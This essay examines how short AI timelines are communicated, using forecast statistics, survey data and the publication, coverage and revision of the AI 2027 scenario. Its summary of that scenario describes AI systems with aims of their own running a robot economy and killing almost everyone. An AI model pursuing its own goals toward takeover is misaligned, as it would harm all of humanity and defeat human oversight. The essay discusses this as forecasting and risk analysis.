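# Whether short AI timelines should be presented to the public as likely outcomes or as low-probability scenarios

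## What a forecast of AI's arrival says, and what forecasters say now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters disagree about when it will arrive. Some see a substantial chance that it will arrive within about five years, and such forecasts are called "short timelines". Many people who hold short timelines also think the technology could do enormous harm. They want to warn the public while there is time to prepare, and they have to decide what to say about when it will arrive.

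One way to tell the public about the possibility of transformative AI within a few years is to lead with an early date as the likely outcome, because a close, concrete threat may move people to act. Another is to present early arrival as a minority chance within a wide range of dates, but still serious enough to prepare for, because that is closer to what many forecasters believe. A third is to leave dates out and talk about the danger and what to do about it.

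### Milestones, timelines and scenarios

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. Although the word suggests a single date, a timeline is strictly a probability distribution over possible dates, which a single year can at best summarize.

Forecasts also depend on the milestone being predicted. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as good as human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, and one could come years before the other. Neither threshold is sharp. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley and plan for it, but once inside they cannot say exactly when they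 entered. Ord thinks AI in 2026 is already in the cloud's hazy edge. He therefore prefers to forecast a milestone with larger consequences, which is AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. Its author may think that course is the most likely one, or only that it is worth examining. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the best-known example, have since moved later and then earlier again. Even an author who thinks 2027 is the most likely year should not expect the story itself to come true, because each added detail makes the full story less likely.

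### One forecast, worked through

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster at the start of 2025 divides 100 percentage points among the years in which AGI might arrive.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 12% | 14% |
| 2027 | 26% | 40% |
| 2028 | 16% | 56% |
| 2029 | 10% | 66% |
| 2030 | 7% | 73% |
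| 2031–2045 | 17% in all | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, which here is 2027, at 26%. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The yearly chances add up to 2 + 12 + 26 = 40% by the end of 2027 and 56% by the end of 2028, so the median falls during 2028. Likewise, the 10th percentile falls during 2026, when the total passes 10%, and the 90th falls at the end of 2045, when it reaches 90%. Forecasters often report the 80% interval, which runs between these two dates, as the range they take seriously.

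Now consider two statements about this forecaster. The first is that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI. The second is that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027. Both are true. To find the most likely year, one compares 2027 with each other year taken singly, and 26% beats every rival. To find out whether AGI will probably have arrived, one compares all the years up to 2027 with all the time that comes after, and there the later dates win by 60% to 40%. (The phrase "by 2027" makes matters worse, because some readers will take it to mean before the year begins. On that reading the chance is only 14%.)

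Most AI forecasts have this lopsided shape. There is a limit to how early AI could arrive, but it could arrive very late, and this long tail makes the median later than the mode. Ord reproduces a forecast from earlier in 2026, since revised, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

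A forecaster's timeline can lengthen even when their opinions about AI haven't changed. Suppose that 2025 and 2026 pass without AGI and our invented forecaster learns nothing else. The 14 points on those two years are gone and 86 remain, so the chance of arrival in 2027 is now 26 out of 86, or about 30%. That is higher than the 26% the forecaster first gave to that year, but lower than the 40% they first gave to arrival by the end of it. The median is now the date by which half of the remaining 86 points fall, and it moves from 2028 to early 2029. A journalist could accurately report this as a longer timeline.

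### Three questions that people merge

People who argue about short AI timelines often treat an answer to one of three questions as an answer to the others: how probable early arrival is, whether a chance of that size warrants action now, and which date belongs in the headline.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not. No sensible passenger would treat the experts' disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano will probably not erupt, but that does not excuse the mayor for carrying on as before.

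These examples work because the stakes are clear and the precautions impose a fairly small burden. People dispute both points about AI, so a sceptic can accept the 20% probability and still oppose a particular policy. But the sceptic cannot go from "probably not" to "no need to act" without addressing the burden of acting.

Participants in this debate apply the label "low-probability" to chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, which are very different claims. Of ten independent warnings at 10%, one should come true on average, compared with four of ten at 40%. The difference also affects which precautions are worth buying. Suppose a precaution would entirely prevent a loss of $100. If it costs $5, it is worth buying at any of the three probabilities. If it costs $15, it is worth buying at 20% or 40% but not at 10%, and if it costs $30, it is worth buying only at 40%. It is safer to call all of these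 minority probabilities, meaning chances below 50%, and then give the number.

Someone who accepts the invented forecast above and thinks it calls for urgent action could still put 2027 (the mode), 2028 (the median), or the whole range from 2026 to 2045 in the headline. Ord suspects that academics expect the public to hear a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. On 19 November 2026, the defence news site Defense One ran Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under a headline in which superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives only the early end of a range and "may" gives no probability, so a forecaster who put the chance at 2% could accept that headline, as could one who put it at 60%.

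### The spread of forecasts at the end of 2026

No group of forecasters has the authority to settle the first question. 80,000 Hours compares five groups and finds a different weakness in each. For instance, AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, while skilled political forecasters may know little about AI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, regularly publishes newer figures. So does the Forecasting Research Institute, whose *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting political events.

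| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |
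| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, with robotic skills | Median November 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Cited in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

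These forecasters appear to disagree by more than twenty years. The gap is partly real disagreement, but it also comes from how the questions were worded and when they were answered.

The survey of researchers is the oldest entry, and its answers were unstable even when they were new. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median had been 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The answers also depended heavily on phrasing, as researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079 when asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents imagined a world that keeps some human workers, such as priests, or were not thinking very carefully.

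The panel's figure of 2050 needs more care than it usually gets. The Forecasting Research Institute introduces it as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But panellists gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, and the median expert puts only 80% on that. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer to 40% than to 50%. By the same reckoning, their conditional 25% by 2039 becomes about 20%, and their conditional 75% by 2065 becomes about 60%. The overall median must then lie somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

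The standard was also high. A commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it first existed.

The same experts gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's effects than when asked about AGI. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium", and a further 11% chance that it will be even more important. The total is 35% for effects that would surely count as transformative, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by almost the same date. The first figure is a mean and the second derives from medians, which may explain part of the gap. Even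 so, readers would get quite different ideas of the panel's views depending on which figure they saw.

Forecasts on Metaculus are earlier. 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2033 for general AI in February 2026, and by late July the median was November 2030. The definition of general AI used there requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of the field, yet a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

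AI lab leaders have long given the earliest dates. A month after the forecast in the table, Amodei restated it quite differently, as "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". These leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have money to raise, which may encourage early forecasts. Still, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds them only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. The newest collective statement from inside the companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), gives no year. In it, 1,171 employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

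Others give a year but no milestone. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean commentary on whether that prediction can be graded, points out that the report does not define AGI. Readers will therefore be able to score the prediction in a year's time using whatever definition they choose.

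Sceptics of short timelines have become less sceptical. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "long" timeline meant seeing no sign of AGI within thirty years. Many who hold long timelines now speak of ten or twenty, and their probability distributions overlap with those of their opponents. Someone who warns that the world could change completely within a few years and a sceptic who says that ten or twenty years is more likely may have the same distribution in mind. Ord accepts both statements, since his median is 2038 and he gives about a one-in-five chance to the next five years.

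This does not resolve every dispute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 post from the *AI 2027* team by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The expert panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039 for a fairly similar milestone. The panel answered six months earlier, and some members may have changed their views since, but no choice of summary statistic will reconcile the two estimates.

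## How AI 2027 was published, reported and revised

The *AI 2027* team has kept a public record of its forecasts since before the scenario came out, so readers can compare what the team believed at each stage with what journalists and White House officials thought it believed.

### Why the authors chose 2027

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that forecast the next five years of AI in the form of a story. Surprisingly many of its predictions were right. He joined OpenAI in 2022, left in disagreement in 2024, and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the sequel, *AI 2027*.

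That sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and much better at coding by the end of 2026. In early 2027 China steals the company's leading model. Over the rest of that year the AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, which the authors think more likely, AI systems with aims of their own run a robot economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a few months' delay is just enough to make the AI safe. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that one would make them look more confident than they were.

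When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, where it had been since late 2022. Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038, eleven years after the events he was describing. These dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI at the level of top human experts. By publication on 3 April 2025, Lifland's median had moved to 2031 and Kokotajlo's to 2028. Kokotajlo changed his only that February, and mainly credited work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on how long AI might take to get from mastering benchmark tests to doing real jobs.

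Neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median was 2027 when they published a scenario with that year in the title. They kept the year partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. Lifland also told the podcast host Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The team considered a one-year shift but decided it would not change any of the implications.

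AI 2027 disclosed the gap in the first footnote on its site. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, was blunter in his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He subtitled it "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and admitted that the team had kept the year partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities. That description suits the team's more cautious members better than Kokotajlo, whose median was only a year later than the story. But people who read only the main page saw none of these qualifications. They read that the scenario "represents our best guess", that its authors' goal was "predictive accuracy", and that it was one of many possible futures.

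The team chose the title after a survey of its members. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", his second "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". The title has had critics, among them the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo now thinks that only his third choice would have been better. (Even that one came with a proposed web address that contained the year.)

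### The first readers

Lifland told Filan that the response to AI 2027 was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The AI Futures Project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

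In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The newspaper ran the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline does not quite match the team's scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 but does not control everything until about 2030. The same month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Axios' *First look* (2026) also lists Vance among the paper's readers.

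Many critics objected to the story as a whole. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and gave "some very small probability" to events unfolding exactly as described. The authors would agree with the second point. Lifland put the specific goals the story gives its AI at perhaps 10% or 20%. But the full story can be improbable without that being evidence against the year it forecasts.

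Other critics examined the mathematics. AI 2027 was published with two timeline models, and in one of them the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. A reader named Peter Johnson found that this assumption outweighed the starting conditions so heavily that the model would produce AGI within a few years even if it began with "a sloth with an abacus". The AI 2027 team conceded that it had built that part quickly and crudely. A longer critique by a blogger called titotal led to further corrections. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

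These flaws matter less to the choice of 2027 than one might expect, because the year came from Kokotajlo's median at the start of 2024, which predated the published timeline models. That median rested on rough arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks. Lifland told Filan that the models were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, not something the team had worked out first and then copied into the story. The five research supplements on the site made it easy to mistake the year for a model's output.

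### August 2025: "effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of promotion, and many users found it disappointing. On 9 August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they were "predicated on a 'rapid take-off' to AGI", in which one model improves itself and leaves all others behind (Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Instead, he saw leading models bunched together and companies constantly overtaking each other. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, 2025). But he cautioned, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

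Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo called the two men's posts "deranged and/or dishonest", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

Krishnan's claim does not fit the timeline in *AI 2027*, which heads its section on mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents" and does not start the rapid take-off until 2027. A mediocre product launch in August 2025 could lower the odds of that take-off, but it could not disprove it. Marcus drew a conclusion similar to Krishnan's from GPT-5 in a New York Times essay, whose headline announced that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) likened such claims to dismissing, in 1911, a 1906 warning of great-power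 war because no war had come yet. Mowshowitz allowed that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, a timeline hardly anyone had forecast.

Sacks's better point was that several companies were in a close race, which is some evidence against *AI 2027*'s picture of a single company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Max Harms, a largely sympathetic critic, had made the same objection in April. But the closeness of the race is little evidence of how fast the field as a whole is moving. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that the biggest result of the launch might be a false sense of security among officials like Sacks.

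By May 2026 the Trump administration was discussing safety standards for new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the White House opposed the company's plan to give more firms access. By that account, officials were reacting to what an existing system could do rather than to a forecast.

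### The "postponed" apocalypse

Kokotajlo's median forecast had meanwhile moved later, to the end of 2029. In November 2025 he wrote on X that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He now usually gave his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

He presumably meant this as a routine update. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied "bro what". Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was furious. In December, Krishnan wrote that "timelines keep expanding", a line collected in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). Marcus concluded that "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027". Kokotajlo did not believe this. In an interview recorded before the team's spring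 revisions, Lifland said he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a chance Marcus had treated as zero.

On 22 November, more than seven months after the main page became public, the authors added a note to the scenario's foreword. They explained that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

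The press ran a second round of stories despite the note. At the end of December the team released a new forecasting model, and in early January the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian's text, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported the news under a headline about a "Leading AI Doomsayer", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

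The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the coverage. Several outlets had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Four had attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the page labelled it as the result of Lifland's settings.

The worst mistake was comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. His mode, or most likely year, for AGI had been 2027, and his median in January 2026 was December 2030, so his forecast appeared to have moved back by nearly four years. His median had actually moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his mode had moved from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029. The Guardian's comparison was odder still, because it set his old mode for automated coding against a date that the model had produced with a colleague's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone was late 2029.

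The journalists were wrong, but they had help. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website so that it showed Kokotajlo's numbers first. With one statistic for each forecaster throughout, the record looks like this:

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
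| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The last row subtracts the shift of roughly 1.5 years that the team announced in April.)

Kokotajlo and Lifland had brought their forecasts forward by decades before they pushed them back by a few years, but news outlets reported only the "delay". Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

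### Marking the scenario against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 against what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a pace, with 1 meaning that events had kept up with the scenario and 0.5 that they had moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so changes the scenario placed within a year were taking about eighteen months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

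The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The company was valued at $500 billion by October, rather than in June as the scenario had predicted.

The 65% figure is uncertain. It is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. Growth in the length of coding tasks scored 1.04 against the curve that the authors had meant to publish and 0.66 against the faulty one that they did publish. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions, though they put the full spreadsheet online. No prediction about 2025 could test the claim that made the scenario famous, that AI would go from automating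 coding to superintelligence in about a year.

A preliminary recount in July 2026 raised the pace to about 75%, and by August the team's estimate was 70–90%.

### The forecasts come back

The team announced its first move back towards earlier dates on 2 April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) focused on the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

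Part of the change came from new measurements and the rest from judgement. METR had improved its test and evaluated newer models, and the authors now thought that the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder must manage tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each it would bring the date forward by about six months, even if AI progressed no faster than before.

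In July the team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. The year in its title is a target, unlike the year in *AI 2027*. Axios describes the proposal as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a way to forecast automated coding that did not depend on task lengths. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* started from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and thought a company could do without human programmers at about 20, so the excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

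Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which combined this method with others, was earlier. His median for automated coding was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts assumed that companies would move as fast as the technology allowed.

In the update of 10 November, every author expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The team's estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so the authors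 disagreed about whether this was more likely than not.

The main reason was a new report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put events five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

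The authors then projected the new figure forward in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's own data on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

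That is a lot to conclude from one report. METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and at 1.3-fold AI's share would be small enough to remove most of the surprise. The methods are also not independent, since several start from what Anthropic and its staff have disclosed about their own work. The team said it had rushed the post because the subject was urgent, and that the post might contain modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusions. The headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", includes none of these cautions. It also omits the condition that nobody slows down, although the team calls for a slowdown in the post. The team had spent a year correcting journalists who treated 2027 as a firm prediction, and its own headline invited the same reading.

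### What can be learned before the date arrives

*AI 2027* offers fairly good evidence that a qualification can be lost even when it is repeated. The authors explained the difference between mode and median in a footnote, in Alexander's launch post and in interviews, but four news organisations still compared the wrong numbers nine months later. Lifland told Filan that the title contributed to a focus on timelines the team had not expected. He was pleased that many readers came to think AI "could happen quickly", but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median.

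The case is much weaker evidence that naming a year drew the scenario's audience. No edition without a date exists for comparison, and the project had other advantages. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record and had fallen out publicly with OpenAI, and Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the success.

Sacks and Krishnan were responding in August 2025 to a disappointing product, and the "postponement" stories were about a revised estimate. These episodes show that officials and reporters may treat a forecast as refuted long before its date arrives. Nobody has missed a date yet, so the episodes can't show how that would affect a forecaster's credibility, or how the public will react if 2028 begins and little has changed.

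The end of 2027 may not settle much about the original forecast either. When he published, Kokotajlo gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by then. Either outcome would be consistent with that estimate, and even if AGI does arrive, people will still disagree about whether 2027 belonged in the title. A deliberate slowdown would leave the team's latest forecast untested. In 2025 the authors bet a sceptic named Diego Basch $100, at even odds, that AI would reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

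## The case for leading with an early date

Some people lead with an early date because they think it is likely. Others think early arrival is plausible but not probable, and publish a vivid story about it anyway. Both groups may put the same year in the headline, but they need different arguments to defend that choice.

Nikola Jurkovic gives an early date because he believes it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks that if the leading company fails to make its AI safe while the AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause, or a much slower pace, within the next six to twelve months. He therefore favours pressing the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and lobbying in California. Without the early date, readers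 would have no reason to prefer these measures to slower ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that people who believe timelines are short should say so "loudly and publicly". Others can then treat the problem as urgent, and the forecasters can "stand corrected" if they are wrong. He made this argument in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

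That principle does not cover an author such as Lifland, whose median was years later than the date in the story, so he needs another reason for using that date. Kokotajlo is a mixed case. On a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security, he called the scenario the future that "seems most likely to us", but added that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a whole range of scenarios.

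### A story gets read, and a dated claim can be checked

Lifland told Filan that AI risk feels "more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read a scenario to the end. He also thought that hardly anyone had worked out, step by step, what an AI takeover would look like. He believed that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably had a clearer idea of the danger than others who came to the field.

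The argument from attention assumes that people prepare only for dangers they have noticed and can picture. A concrete story helps with both, and it needs dates, but a story set in 2035 can be just as concrete as one set in 2027. The case for using the earlier date therefore also requires showing either that nearer dates attract more attention, which experiments could test, or that early arrival matters more.

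A second argument is that dated claims can be checked. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". They write that by "sticking our necks out" and encouraging critics to disagree in public, they make it possible to judge years later who was right. They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

At least one critic accepted the challenge. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger Lunt quotes Scott Alexander's hope that people would find the scenario totally wrong and "write their own thing". Lunt thought the predictions were far off and had been looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but he realised that gloating would not count unless he had registered his own predictions, so he published them. Lifland was disappointed with the replies overall. Some people sent in alternative scenarios, but they were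 less exciting than the team had hoped.

The argument that forecasts should be checkable supports calling an early date "likely" more than calling it "plausible". If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, that counts against a forecaster who said it probably would, but much less against one who gave it a 40% chance. The checkable part of *AI 2027* was its smaller predictions along the way. The team could not have graded its predictions for 2025 if it had published only a vague warning.

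### Detail makes a story more believable and less probable

Readers may believe a detailed story more than they should. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

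Eighty-five percent of the students chose the feminist bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The chance of A and B together cannot exceed the chance of B alone. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and does not sound like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the option resemble her more, even though fewer people fit it. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

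They found the same pattern in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%.

Experience did not protect people from the error. That July, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with the same suspension, and put the chance of both at 0.47%, more than three times as high. (All four averages are geometric means, which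 reduce the pull of a few very high answers.)

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none could notice the contradiction. Most readers of *AI 2027* are in a similar position. They read about one route to superintelligence in 2027, which includes a theft by China, a leak to the New York Times and a committee vote, without first writing down the chance of superintelligence in 2027 by any route. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 35% chance. Yet each step helps to explain the next, and Tversky and Kahneman found that a plausible cause can make an outcome seem more likely. Yudkowsky had long complained about futurists telling such detailed stories. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, he responds to an imaginary forecast of an arms race by asking, "how do you know it will be China?"

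The experiments show that the two estimates cannot both be right, but they do not show which one is wrong. Perhaps the students who answered 2.2% had forgotten about earthquakes and should have given a higher figure for floods of every kind. I think the best defence of a vivid scenario is that it can remind people of possibilities they have overlooked.

People who cannot imagine how AI could become superintelligent within three years may put the chance too low, and a believable account of how it could happen corrects them. But the author cannot control how much each reader's estimate rises. The same story may move one reader from 1% to 15% and another from 30% to 80%.

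Lifland accepts that adding detail makes the scenario less probable. He told Filan that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as when AI would take off and whether it would develop its own aims, the team tried to describe what they thought most likely, then filled in particulars they knew were improbable. Those particulars gave readers more to argue with than a vaguer account would have.

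Tversky and Kahneman recognise the same trade-off. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They suggest valuing a message by how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the chance that it is true. They do not think this trade-off fully explains their results, because people made the same mistake when they gave numerical estimates or chose between bets.

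Lifland also points out that a story made only of likely events would be too calm. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of something extraordinary. Any given month will probably pass without such an event, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. He thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though adding more would have given critics "more ammo".

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that writers who build a scenario by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step are prone to the planning fallacy. This is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that it goes to plan. The essay lists steep tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack and a war among the events that might intervene. Most surprises of this kind would cause delay, so a scenario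 that leaves them out will tend to predict dates that are too early.

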